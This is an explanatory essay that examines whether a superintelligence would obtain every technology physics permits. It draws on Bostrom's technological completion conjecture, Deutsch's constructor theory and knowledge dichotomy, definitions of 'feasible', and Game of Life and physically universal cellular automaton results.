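# Would a superintelligence reach every feasible technology?

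## What exactly is the claim, and who has made it?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that would far exceed humans at thinking in general, including in science, engineering and strategy. Some writers argue that a sufficiently capable superintelligence would discover and build whatever the laws of nature permit. This view conflates several claims of very different strength, and the weaker ones have far more defenders than the strongest.

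### What counts as a superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good stated the idea early and clearly in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Humans would need to invent only the first such machine, because it could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion".

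The philosopher Nick Bostrom kept the breadth of Good's definition. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he describes a superintelligence as much better than a human brain at almost any kind of intellectual work, and lists technological creativity among its strengths. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes it similarly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest.

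Both men compare the machine with individual people. That is a low bar for a claim about technology, because jet engines and vaccines are developed by companies and whole research fields, not by single people starting from nothing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, therefore compares it with groups. The report uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that beats large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably do better than that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because humans could otherwise match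 any superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the task.

These comparisons are based on a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Genewein and colleagues use it loosely. On this measure, intelligence is a continuum, with a theoretical upper end occupied by an ideal agent that no computer could run. This gives some meaning to a phrase like "sufficiently capable", since one can always ask about a system further up the scale.

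A superintelligence, then, is a system that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks but is still bound by physical law. Genewein and colleagues write that an ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they tabulate limits from physics and complexity theory. They also decline to promise that it could cure ageing, upload human brains or build Dyson spheres, which are vast structures for capturing a star's energy. The definition compares cognitive abilities and doesn't mention technology, so anyone who says a superintelligence will have every technology is adding a substantive claim.

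### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The best-known claim about reaching every technology concerns humanity and doesn't depend on machines. Bostrom's 2009 paper compares four families of futures (extinction, repeated collapse, a permanent plateau and a "posthuman" condition), which requires some view of where technology goes in the long run. He first says that if development continues on a broad front, one might expect people to obtain most of the important basic capabilities that technology could give them. He then offers a bolder version, the Technological Completion Conjecture, which says that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will sooner or later obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom used the same wording in *Superintelligence*. *Differential technological development*,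 a compilation of writings on how to steer research, quotes that book at length.

Each qualifying word narrows the conjecture considerably. "Basic", for example, limits which capabilities it covers. Bostrom understands technology broadly, as useful information that people can pass on. A tractor is an artefact, and the technology is the knowledge of how to make one. A capability is what such knowledge lets people do. He does not define "basic", but it naturally reads as meaning general abilities, such as crossing an ocean in a day, and not the particular devices that might provide them. If aeroplanes provide that ability, never building a vacuum tunnel that could also provide it would not disprove the conjecture.

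"Important" excludes trivial capabilities. Physics surely permits a machine that folds one particular napkin into one particular shape, but the claim wouldn't be refuted if nobody ever built it. However, Bostrom gives no test of importance, so a defender could always dismiss a capability that is never achieved as unimportant. A convincing counterexample would have to be something that people badly want.

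The condition "do not effectively cease" excludes futures in which research ends through extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a permanent worldwide decision to stop. It sets no deadline, and it applies to research as a whole. A civilisation that continued its science but forever declined to develop one important capability would therefore still meet the condition, and would be a counterexample to the conjecture.

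Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be consistent with physical law and material constraints but so hard to develop that even endless effort would not reach it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do. He answers both possibilities with an analogy in which research effort is sand poured into a large but finite box, which represents all the basic capabilities some possible technology could provide. Where the sand is poured determines which corner fills first, but if the pouring never stops, the whole box fills. The sand spreads because better instruments and understanding in one field make progress easier in neglected fields, until even a tiny effort is enough.

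The picture is helpful, but it assumes that the box is finite and has no sealed compartments. A sceptic disputes the second assumption. Bostrom argues against a permanent plateau on the grounds that a long series of individually feasible steps takes only time, so only a different kind of difficulty could stop progress for good. His example is an enormously complex, error-intolerant system that engineers could neither reach by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. He finds the existing arguments for such "complexity barriers" problematic. He adds that the sceptic would have to find barriers in biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence alike, since any one of them might lead to the posthuman condition.

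That last reply works against the plateau, because one available route is enough to leave it. It does not support the completion conjecture, which would be false if every route to even one important capability were blocked, however many other routes remained.

Bostrom allows that a reader might find the conjecture broadly plausible, doubt that it is strictly true, and look for exceptions. He also distinguishes obtaining a capability from using it, since people may have a capability and never use it. In 2014 he returned to the subject to discuss a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a dangerous line of research and is told that somebody will develop the technology anyway. Bostrom answers that even if a technology is bound to come, it matters when it comes, who develops it and in what circumstances.

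Others have restated the claim less carefully. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, at first kept the phrase "important basic capabilities". An editor later replaced it with "all possible technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics", which drops both "important" and "basic" and so includes the napkin machine. After its last edit, in March 2023, the entry still credited Bostrom with a similarly unrestricted hypothesis.

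### Technological maturity

If research never stops and the conjecture is true, technological development has an end state. Bostrom calls this technological maturity, a state in which capabilities are close to the most that anyone could ever achieve. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, he defined it in terms of economic productivity and control over nature, and he classed humanity surviving without ever reaching it as a kind of existential catastrophe. Because maturity only requires capabilities close to the maximum, a mature civilisation could still lack a few possible technologies.

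The concept lets Bostrom say something about the far future without predicting the route to it. Nobody can say much about the order in which inventions will arrive or what societies will do with them. Bostrom argues that the capabilities eventually available may be easier to foresee, because one can study what physics permits. The engineer Eric Drexler called this "theoretical applied science", in which researchers use simulation and derivation from established physical law to examine systems that nobody can yet build. Bostrom grants that the method will not always settle whether a technology is feasible. If it shows that a technology is feasible, and the conjecture holds, people will one day be able to build it.

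In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom uses technological maturity as a starting point for questions about value. He supposes that the transition to a world with superintelligence has gone well and, according to the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*, outlines technologies that he considers physically possible and available at technological maturity. He then asks how good such a world would be to live in. That kind of argument would probably still work if one or two exotic devices turned out to be unattainable, unlike an argument that a superintelligence will certainly have a particular device.

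Other writers use "technological maturity" more loosely. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that engages with Bostrom's later work, uses it to mean the point at which exponential growth levels off into an S-curve. But growth can level off far below what physics allows, as in one of Bostrom's own plateau scenarios, so a flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks that technology has reached its physical limits.

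### From a civilisation to a single intelligence

The completion conjecture is about a civilisation with unlimited time, whereas the strong claim is that any sufficiently capable intelligence will obtain every feasible technology. To infer the strong claim from the conjecture, a reader has to replace the civilisation with a single system.

That step can be argued from Bostrom's 2014 book, which distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks as humans do but faster, a collective one consists of many smaller intellects, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that each is best at different tasks, so their "direct reach" differs, but each could eventually produce the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. A civilisation's researchers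 are a slow and badly coordinated collective intelligence. Genewein and colleagues add that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances running in parallel. If such a system can out-think any group of humans, it seems that it would eventually discover everything the civilisation would.

This carries over the thinking but omits other things, including unlimited time. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years put 300,000 expert-years into a problem, which is roughly the effort an ASI can beat under DeepMind's definition. The definition doesn't guarantee that an ASI could develop a technology that needs thirty million expert-years. The system could keep working or build a more capable successor. But if a discovery needs N years of effort, a system that works k times as fast still needs N/k years. That speed helps a great deal when N is a thousand, but it doesn't help if no finite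 amount of time would be enough.

A civilisation also has mines, laboratories and factories, and billions of people who want different things. The scientists in Bostrom's funding story rely on those differences when they argue that someone will pursue any powerful technology. A single system may have one set of aims and little use for most physically possible technologies.

So the strong claim needs an argument of its own, and it takes four premises:

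1. Every feasible technology has a design, that is, a finite description of what to make and how to make it.
2. An intelligence inside the universe can come to know that design.
3. Enough intelligence will find it.
4. An intelligence that finds the design will build the technology.

Premise 1 is easy to accept if technology is transmissible information, as Bostrom treats it, although "feasible" can mean anything from consistent with physics to achievable by people starting from where we are now. The best support for premise 2 is the physicist David Deutsch's argument that lack of knowledge is the only obstacle to achieving whatever the laws of nature allow. Premise 4 also depends on materials and motives, which a design does not supply.

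Premise 3 could mean that for each feasible technology there is some level of intelligence that would find it, or that a single level would find them all. The strong claim requires the second reading, because it is about any system above some threshold. If the number of technologies is finite, and a more intelligent system can always find what a less intelligent one could, the two readings are equivalent, because the highest level required for any one technology is enough for all of them. If the number is infinite, the required levels might rise without limit, and then no finite intelligence would be enough for all of them.

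A list of important basic capabilities is plausibly finite, like Bostrom's box, but a list of every feasible technology is much longer and possibly infinite. A defender could borrow Bostrom's remark, made about cyclical views of history, that any finite part of the universe may permit only finitely many configurations. The list would then be finite, but so long that completing it might require more intelligence than any physical system could have.

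### Four versions of the claim

The four positions in the table differ in their use of the words "some", "all", "any" and "soon". If a superintelligence comes to exist and lasts, each position roughly implies the one above it.

| Version | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Some | A superintelligence would obtain some technologies that lie beyond present human ones. |
| All, eventually | If development never ceases, then for every feasible technology there is a time by which someone has it. |
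| All, by any superintelligence (the strong claim) | For every sufficiently capable system and every feasible technology, there is a time by which that system has it. |
| All, soon | There is one short period, the same for every technology, within which any such system has them all. |

People who take superintelligence seriously mostly agree that it would reach some new technologies, since a system that outperforms entire research fields would presumably invent something. Genewein and colleagues put even this cautiously. They think nobody can rule out continued acceleration, and they describe the prospect of a series of social transformations as AI brings breakthroughs in many areas of science and technology.

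Writers who stress speed also mostly claim that superintelligence would develop some technologies quickly, not every feasible one. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss a century of progress in a decade, and note that the century from 1925 to 2025 produced jet aircraft, radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, writes that superintelligence in military research could quickly take a country through decades of progress. Either development would change the world enormously, but neither would show whether the list of possible technologies has an end, or whether anyone would reach it. The pace is also uncertain. Bostrom reports the sceptic's point that the easiest improvements come first, so an intelligence explosion requires intelligence to grow faster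 than the difficulty of the next improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar balance between growing ability and growing difficulty in research generally, and think the outcome is very hard to forecast.

Bostrom conjectures that all important basic capabilities that technology could provide will eventually be obtained. The EA Forum entry states the claim without limiting it to important basic capabilities.

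The strong claim, that any sufficiently capable system will obtain every feasible technology, is harder to find in print. Good's remark about the last invention comes close, but he meant that humans would have no further need to invent, which could be true even if the machines never managed some things. Bostrom came closer in a 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced artificial intelligence, where he thought it likely that the first superintelligence would quickly develop every technology people could then foresee, along with an unspecified number of others. That is still less than every feasible technology, and he called it only likely. None of these writers makes the strong claim, let alone says that it would happen soon. But anyone who concludes that a superintelligence would have a technology simply because physics allows it is relying on the strong claim, whether or not they would endorse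 it.

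## Is lack of knowledge the only obstacle to what physics allows?

The best argument that physics sets the only real limit on technology comes from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), excerpted at length in Nat Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, he claims that the laws of nature either forbid a physical transformation or leave it "achievable, given the right knowledge". He calls this a "momentous dichotomy", and it implies that lack of knowledge is the only obstacle to any transformation that physics permits.

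Deutsch thinks knowledge gives people very great power over their surroundings. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an attempt to reconcile his views with those of forecasters and Bayesians, retells his thought experiment about a region of space that contains only hydrogen. With the right knowledge, travellers could make tiny machines there, use them to make bigger ones, and turn the hydrogen into everything a settlement needs. Deutsch thinks his home county of Oxfordshire is less different from that region than it looks. In its primeval state it might have killed him within hours, but people now live there comfortably because they learned to make clothes, houses and medicine.

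Deutsch (2012) argues for the dichotomy by elimination in *Constructor Theory*, which develops the idea formally. He supposes that nobody ever manages to perform some transformation well. That might be an accident, because nobody happened to try. Or people might lack the knowledge or the wealth, which Deutsch calls a "parochial" obstacle because it comes from their circumstances, not from nature. The only other possibility is an obstacle that would remain whatever anyone knew. A true statement that such an obstacle exists would express a law of nature, so a law would forbid the transformation.

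Most of the weight here rests on the words "possible" and "law", and Deutsch gives both of them unusual meanings.

### Tasks and constructors

Physicists usually specify an initial state and laws of motion, then work out what happens next. In constructor theory, Deutsch proposes starting instead with which transformations can be caused, which cannot, and why. He motivates the change with the example of a perpetual motion machine that doesn't work. We could explain the failure by saying that a particular axle exerts too little torque on a wheel, or that a working version would violate the conservation of energy. Both explanations are true, but an inventor who knew only the first might waste years replacing the axle.

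In this theory, a *task* is a set of permitted inputs, each paired with one or more permitted outputs. A *constructor* is anything that can turn each permitted input into one of its permitted outputs and remain able to do so again. Chemical catalysts are an example, and a well-maintained factory comes close. A machine that stops when its internal battery runs down is not a constructor, because its last run leaves it unable to do another. The machine without its battery may still be a constructor for a related task whose inputs include a charged battery.

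Real machines make errors and wear out, so Deutsch calls a task *possible* if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could keep its ability to do so. Otherwise the task is impossible. A task can be possible even if nothing that can perform it ever exists anywhere in the universe.

Ammonia provides an example of each kind. With an iron catalyst and a suitable container, three molecules of hydrogen and one of nitrogen can combine to make two molecules of ammonia. The same ingredients can't make three molecules of ammonia, because each one needs a nitrogen atom and there are only two. This limit comes from the inputs and outputs, so it also applies to catalysts that nobody has discovered.

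Deutsch hopes the theory will also help with harder cases. People have disputed whether controlled fusion, immortality and "molecular assemblers" (machines that would build things molecule by molecule) are possible, and he complains that these disputes have depended more on intuition than on science. Conventional physics can show that a task is impossible because it breaks a known law, but it cannot show that a task is possible until somebody has designed a constructor for it. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will have a technology nobody can yet design therefore needs some general principle, of the kind Deutsch is looking for, to show that the technology is possible.

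### How well established is the theory?

Constructor theory is still a research programme. Deutsch (2012) acknowledged in *Constructor Theory*, an interview with the website Edge, that it did not yet have a workable algebra. He was then developing one with the physicist Chiara Marletto, who has since applied the approach to information, thermodynamics and the reproduction of living things. Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026), in *Tests of constructor theory*, review the experiments that bear on it. All three are proponents of the theory, so their account is sympathetic.

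Its principles are laws that other laws must obey, much as every theory of particular particles and forces must conserve energy. Under the composition principle, any suitably connected network of possible tasks is itself a possible task. The interoperability principle implies that information in one physical medium can be copied into any other with enough capacity. Physicists can test such principles only indirectly, by testing the theories that obey them or by showing that something they forbid is possible.

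An experiment has already examined tasks that are possible in one direction but impossible in reverse, such as turning work entirely into heat. This asymmetry is puzzling because the known laws of motion run equally well backwards. Marletto and colleagues describe a model in which a single qubit (the quantum version of a bit) meets a long series of other qubits and partly swaps states with each. In theory, as the series gets longer, it can go on scrambling orderly qubits more and more accurately, but the same arrangement can't go on restoring scrambled ones, even though each swap is reversible. A team led by M. Genovese ran the model with single photons and observed the asymmetry. The result shows that Deutsch's notion of impossibility is compatible with quantum theory, but it doesn't favour his theory over standard physics, because the model is itself standard quantum theory.

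Physicists have yet to perform a more ambitious test, in which they would put each of two masses, on the order of nanograms, into a superposition of two positions and let them interact only through gravity. If the masses became entangled, gravity could not be a purely classical field, provided that the interoperability principle holds and that nothing acts directly at a distance. Entanglement would therefore support the principle indirectly. A lack of entanglement would be harder to interpret, because Marletto and colleagues say it could mean that gravity is classical, that current theories of quantum gravity predict the effect wrongly, or that one of the assumed principles is false.

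Neither experiment tests the dichotomy itself, so a physicist could accept both results and still suspect that some permitted transformations will always be out of reach. Sean Carroll, a physicist outside the programme, says in the podcast interview *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation* that after talking to both Marletto and Deutsch he still doesn't know whether the wider theory will turn out to be very useful, though he is open to it.

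### Is the dichotomy true by definition?

A sceptic may object that it is hard to see what could count against Deutsch's claim. If someone points to an obstacle that no knowledge could remove, Deutsch will call it a law of nature. His proposal in Edge's *Deutsch's Law* invites a similar objection. It says that every interesting problem is soluble, and so inherently insoluble problems are boring, though Deutsch adds that, in the long run, what is interesting is a matter of objective fact and not of taste. Bostrom's completion conjecture can be defended in a similar way, because a counterexample could be dismissed as not "important".

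Deutsch would answer the charge that his dichotomy is trivial by starting from what a law is. He thinks a law has to be part of a good explanation, and a good explanation has to do more than protect the claim it was invented to save. He rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that laws merely summarise whatever happens. On that view the dichotomy would be trivial, because any permanent failure would be a regularity and so a law.

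Deutsch gives the example of beta decay, a form of radioactivity. In the 1920s, experiments seemed to show that an atomic nucleus lost more energy than the products carried away. Wolfgang Pauli guessed that an undetected particle carried away the rest. If that guess had done nothing except save the conservation of energy, Deutsch says, physicists would have abandoned both the particle and the conservation law. They kept both because the particle soon explained other observations too. By the same standard, "nobody can ever build this device" is not yet a law. Someone would have to explain why nobody can, and the explanation would have to hold up in other cases.

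So the dichotomy does exclude something, an obstacle that is permanent and universal but has no explanation. Deutsch accepts the risk that one exists. He told Edge that he sometimes catches himself "grasping for a third possibility", and that the whole theory fails if there is one. A third possibility would be hard to recognise, because a permanent, unexplained obstacle looks exactly like one that people haven't yet learned to remove. Support for the dichotomy will therefore have to come mainly from the success of the theory around it, and that success is modest so far.

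A second problem, which matters more for predictions about technology, is that the laws in Deutsch's dichotomy include all the laws nobody has discovered yet. They also include what he calls emergent laws, which govern large collections of particles and may not follow from the laws for each particle. He thinks the second law of thermodynamics is one. Bostrom's "complexity barriers" to building very intricate systems could also be emergent laws. If such a barrier existed, the dichotomy would still hold, but no one could build the technology that the barrier ruled out.

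Deutsch's answer to this relies on the composition principle, which says that if every step in building an intricate system is a possible task, and the steps connect properly, then building the whole system is possible too. This is a substantial claim about nature, because it would rule out barriers that arise only from the number of steps. Deutsch also says that the principle, as he states it, may be only an approximation. Until physicists know whether it is true, saying that no known law forbids a technology is a much weaker claim than saying that nothing forbids it.

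### Having the knowledge and getting it

If true, the dichotomy guarantees that suitable knowledge would be enough to perform any possible task, but not that anyone can get that knowledge.

No law of physics forbids opening a safe with a random hundred-digit combination that nobody wrote down. Anyone who knew the combination could open it in a minute. But if the safe can't be forced and gives no hint when a guess is partly right, anyone else would have to try the combinations one by one. At a trillion per second, that might take more than 10⁷⁰ times the present age of the universe. Most technologies aren't like this safe, because partial successes give engineers clues. Still, the example shows that something can be achievable given the right knowledge and yet not be achievable by us.

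To close the gap, Deutsch needs a further claim about how people acquire knowledge. He makes it in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an email interview with the science writer John Horgan. He says that every evil is caused by a lack of knowledge, that reason and science can attain that knowledge, and that only the laws of physics put insurmountable obstacles in the way of creating it. This exception matters because creating knowledge is a physical process that requires computation, evidence, energy and time, and physics limits the supply of each. The laws of physics might therefore permit a machine but prevent anyone from discovering how to make it.

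Deutsch's paper classes a task as impossible if its constructor could never be made from naturally occurring resources, even if the constructor could go on existing once there was one. A defender of the dichotomy could treat undiscoverable designs in the same way. If no process that starts from natural resources could produce the necessary knowledge, then the task was never possible, and the dichotomy would still hold. But this makes it much harder to show that a technology is possible. One would have to show that the finished device breaks no law and also that somebody could discover how to make it, which is what the believer in an all-achieving superintelligence set out to prove.

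The passage that Nat Eliason quotes covers transformations performed "in a given time with given resources", so Deutsch treats time and resources as part of the task. Making gold from hydrogen is then a huge family of tasks, one for each combination of hydrogen supplied, gold required and energy available. If the hydrogen has mass m and the gold must have mass M, relativity makes the task impossible whenever the available energy is less than (M − m)c², where c is the speed of light. Making a kilogram of gold from a gram of hydrogen takes at least about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, or 25 terawatt-hours, and Deutsch presumes that no real constructor could come close to that minimum.

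In that example we can work out roughly where the boundary lies from a known law, but we can never do so from the dichotomy alone. A treatment that reverses ageing within ten years, using a stated amount of equipment, is either possible or impossible, but we can't tell which from Deutsch's argument. Because he counts a shortage of wealth as parochial, a task can remain possible in his sense for a civilisation that will never have the means to perform it.

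### Why Deutsch is an awkward ally

Even with all these qualifications, Deutsch's view of minds makes it difficult to use his optimism to show that a superintelligence would obtain every feasible technology. He holds that humans are already "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. He uses the word "people" for humans, intelligent aliens and any future artificial general intelligence, and told Carroll that there is nothing beyond people. In his view, an artificial mind might think many times faster than a human, but in principle it could not explain anything that a human couldn't.

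Deutsch bases this on two kinds of universality. The less controversial one comes from Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that a single simple machine could carry out any computation that any other machine of its type could. Deutsch says human brains can do the same given enough time and memory, and that people can extend both by writing things down, living longer, or passing a project on through the generations. The other concerns explanation. He concedes that it is very controversial but finds the argument for it just as compelling.

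If he is right, the phrase "any sufficiently capable intelligence" already applies to humans, so we can check the strong claim against human history, which gives it little support. Quillette's *The Unconstrained Vision of David Deutsch*, an essay on his politics and philosophy, quotes him describing human history as "a long period of complete failure" to make progress. For perhaps 100,000 years people suffered and wanted things, yet their tools changed so slowly that artefacts made 10,000 years apart can be indistinguishable. On Deutsch's account, those people had the same universal minds as modern scientists, so the capacity to create knowledge was not enough to make anyone create it quickly. He has never said that it was. When he says that problems are soluble, he means that the right knowledge would solve them, not that someone will find it.

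Bostrom compares research to sand filling a box, which assumes that the box is finite. But Deutsch told Horgan that he expects no final theory of physics, because deeper theories will always reveal deeper problems, and that people will always be at "the beginning of infinity". If new theories keep bringing new technologies, no civilisation or machine will ever have them all.

Many scientists reject Deutsch's view of minds. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suspected that the universe is "queerer than we can suppose", and Richard Dawkins agrees. Human brains evolved to deal with a narrow range of sizes and speeds, so on this view we understand as much physics as we do partly by luck. Some truths might be as far beyond us as relativity is beyond a chimpanzee. Bostrom's category of quality superintelligence also fits this view. He and Deutsch disagree less than they seem to, because Bostrom is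 talking about what humans can do in practice and Deutsch about what they can do in principle. But the chimpanzee comparison is also a claim about what is possible in principle, since nobody thinks a chimpanzee would master relativity if it had more time.

The essay in Fallible Pieces collects several of Deutsch's replies. One is that critics confuse understanding a thing with finding it intuitive. Physicists understand curved spacetime even though it feels wrong to everyone. This is a good answer to people who merely find quantum theory strange, but it doesn't rule out ideas that humans are unable to form.

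He also argues that an unknowable region could not stay separate from the rest. Whatever happened there would affect things we do understand, so if any knowledge lay beyond us, all of it would. But the history of physics suggests the effect could be milder. For two centuries, astronomers who knew nothing of relativity used Newton's theory to predict the planets' movements extremely well, apart from a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A truth beyond human understanding might likewise show up as a persistent anomaly in theories that otherwise worked.

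Turing's result doesn't settle the matter either. A person with enough patience and paper could carry out the program of a far better mind step by step, and produce its answers without understanding any of them. To conclude that humans could understand everything such a mind understands, Deutsch needs the controversial kind of universality, which Turing's result doesn't address.

Suppose that minds do differ in quality and that a superintelligence could grasp ideas no human ever will. It might well invent things that we never could. But that would also remove Deutsch's reason for thinking that any mind can understand everything. If some ideas are beyond humans because of how human minds are built, others may be beyond the superintelligence for the same reason, and some feasible technologies might depend on those ideas.

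## What would "feasible" have to mean?

Engineers call a project feasible if they can finish it with the money and time they have. Physicists sometimes use the word for anything that breaks no law of nature. The table lists five senses, from weakest to strongest, and each includes the requirements of those above it.

| Sense | What it requires | Example that fails here but passes every earlier test |
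|---|---|---|
| Logically consistent | Its description contains no contradiction. | A ruler-and-compass method for trisecting every angle |
| Allowed | It is consistent with the laws of physics. | A perpetual motion machine |
| Reachable | Some physical process that starts from the present state of the world would produce it. | A fleet of spacecraft heavier than all the matter that anyone starting from Earth could ever collect |
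| Findable | Someone could identify its design with the computation and evidence available. | A device that opens a safe by dialling its random, unrecorded hundred-digit combination |
| Buildable | Someone could make it with the matter, energy and time available. | For a civilisation confined to Earth, a copper cable to the nearest star beyond the Sun |

The copper cable would be easy to design. But even if it were only one square centimetre in cross-section, it would need about 36 trillion tonnes of copper, more than 30,000 times the world's known reserves. A civilisation that mined other planets might be able to build it. Whether a technology is "findable" or "buildable" therefore depends on who is searching or building, but whether it is "allowed" does not.

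When people ask what technologies are "reachable", they are asking what could come about if the people and machines now in the world acted differently, given the same laws of physics and the same supply of matter. The definition has to allow for different actions because otherwise, if the laws were deterministic, only the one future that follows from the present state of the world would be reachable.

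### An empty claim or an unsupported one

If "feasible" means "obtainable by any sufficiently capable intelligence", no failure to obtain a technology could count against the strong claim. Suppose a superintelligence works for a million years and never obtains some technology that people badly want. A defender of the claim can reply that the technology evidently wasn't feasible. The claim therefore gives us no reason to expect any particular invention, and the only open question is whether the system would choose to obtain everything it could.

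If "feasible" means only "allowed", the claim does make predictions. But then its defender has to explain how a superintelligence would obtain every allowed technology, and sceptics doubt that it would. Deutsch's notion of a possible task doesn't provide that explanation, because a task can be possible in his sense even if no one ever acquires the knowledge needed to perform it.

An argument can easily slip from one meaning to the other. Someone might argue that no known law forbids a machine that repairs ageing cells, and that a superintelligence would obtain every feasible technology, so it would have the machine. The first step shows at most that physical law allows the machine. The second is safe only if "feasible" means "obtainable". If the word keeps one meaning throughout, one of the two steps needs far more support.

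### From allowed to reachable

Conservation laws are the simplest reason why something allowed might be out of reach. The laws of electromagnetism would permit a world with a different total electric charge from ours, but no known process changes the total, so nobody can turn our world into that one. Deutsch distinguishes conserved quantities from things that merely stay the same when left alone. In an isolated crystal, both the total energy and the arrangement of the atoms remain constant. A suitable machine could rearrange the atoms, but nothing could change the energy without taking it from, or giving it to, something else.

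Distance limits the matter and energy that any civilisation starting from Earth can ever use, however clever it is. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a spacecraft that left today could never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 billion light-years away, even at almost the speed of light. Roughly 95 per cent of the volume of the observable universe is already beyond that horizon. The limit on matter and energy is far too high to matter for medicines or ordinary computers, but it matters for a claim about every technology, because many machines could in principle be larger than any given size.

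### What toy universes show

It is harder to tell whether some arrangements of matter are out of reach even with plenty of matter. Nobody has settled this for real physics, but mathematicians have settled it for some toy universes with simple laws. The best known is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours. Systems like this, in which every cell follows the same local rule, are called cellular automata.

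Some patterns in the Game of Life can exist only at the very start, because no earlier arrangement of cells leads to them. Even a pattern that can last forever may be impossible to make. *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* (Salo and Törmä, 2022) describes a stable object containing a patch that no other pattern can produce. If the patch is on the grid now, it must have been there at every earlier step, so no machine on the grid could build the object, even though the rules allow it to exist.

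Whether something is reachable can also depend on how late it is and on what else exists. Salo and Törmä showed that, for every number n, some pattern can appear n steps after the start but never later. *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared* (Gan, Li and Zhu, 2026) proves, partly by computer, that two patterns can each appear arbitrarily late, but never on the same grid, however far apart they are. Each pattern requires a stripe of repeating cells at earlier times, and the further back we go, the longer the stripe must be. One pattern's stripe is vertical and the other's is horizontal, so far enough back the two would have to cross, but they require different states for a cell where they meet. A civilisation in such a world might be able to have either of two things but not both.

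Even someone who knows the rules exactly may be unable to work out what they permit. *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2023) proves that no algorithm can tell, for every endlessly repeating pattern in the game, whether any earlier state leads to it.

Life's rule destroys information, since many different grids can lead to the same next grid, whereas the known laws of motion in real physics are reversible. In a reversible world every state has a predecessor, so no pattern can exist only at the start. But a state might still have only predecessors that nobody could bring about.

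Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, asked whether the mathematics of physics describes states and processes that could never occur. Quantum computing gives some reason to think it doesn't. Researchers have shown how to approximate any operation on a set of qubits by combining operations on one or two at a time, although some of these would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. But a qubit uses only a small part of what a particle can do, and the theory treats the lasers and computers that control the qubits as if they were outside the system.

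Janzing wanted a model in which the controller obeys the same laws as the thing it controls. He called a cellular automaton *physically universal* if, for any finite region and any transformation of its contents, some arrangement of the surrounding cells makes the automaton carry out that transformation by itself. This is a stronger requirement than being able to run any computer program. To illustrate the difference, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* imagines a universe whose inhabitants can search for counterexamples in number theory but can't build a shelter.

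Life is not physically universal, because a lone live cell dies at once and leaves no trace for any machinery outside to detect. Reversible automata can fail too, if their rules permit walls that nothing can penetrate or destroy. Aaronson's student Luke Schaeffer found one that is physically universal (*A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, 2014). Its particles travel diagonally across a grid and affect each other only when exactly three meet in a two-by-two block. If nothing interferes, the particles in any finite region soon escape in four clouds.

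To transform a region, we place other particles around it in advance. Some of them intercept the clouds and convert them into a column of bits. Others act as logic gates, which compute what the region originally contained and what it should contain instead. The system then sends four new clouds back in, timed so that they meet and form the desired pattern. Schaeffer estimates that even a simple change to a ten-by-ten square would take about 50,000 steps, but the time grows only polynomially with the size of the region and the complexity of the change. *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (Salo and Törmä, 2015) soon described a one-dimensional version, and *A Physically Universal Quantum Cellular Automaton* (Schaeffer, 2015) described a quantum one.

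Simple, reversible laws can allow every finite pattern to be reached, provided that the surroundings are right. This counts against the view that one part of a world could never have complete control over another.

Aaronson says he doesn't know whether our own laws are like that, and that the answer would depend on how we define physical universality for a world with quantum mechanics and gravity. Broad principles such as symmetry, reversibility and particle conservation are not enough to decide it. Schaeffer chose his rule from a family of eight that all have these properties, but another rule in the family permits indestructible walls, which rule out physical universality.

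A more serious limitation is that physical universality guarantees only that a suitable set-up exists, not that anyone could bring it about. Aaronson calls Schaeffer's construction "wildly sensitive to the tiniest amount of noise". An inhabitant of the grid would have to put every particle in exactly the right place, using machinery that somebody had already arranged just as carefully. In Janzing's model, we can pass this problem to a controller of the controller, but we can never remove it. To show that something is reachable, we would have to start from its actual surroundings.

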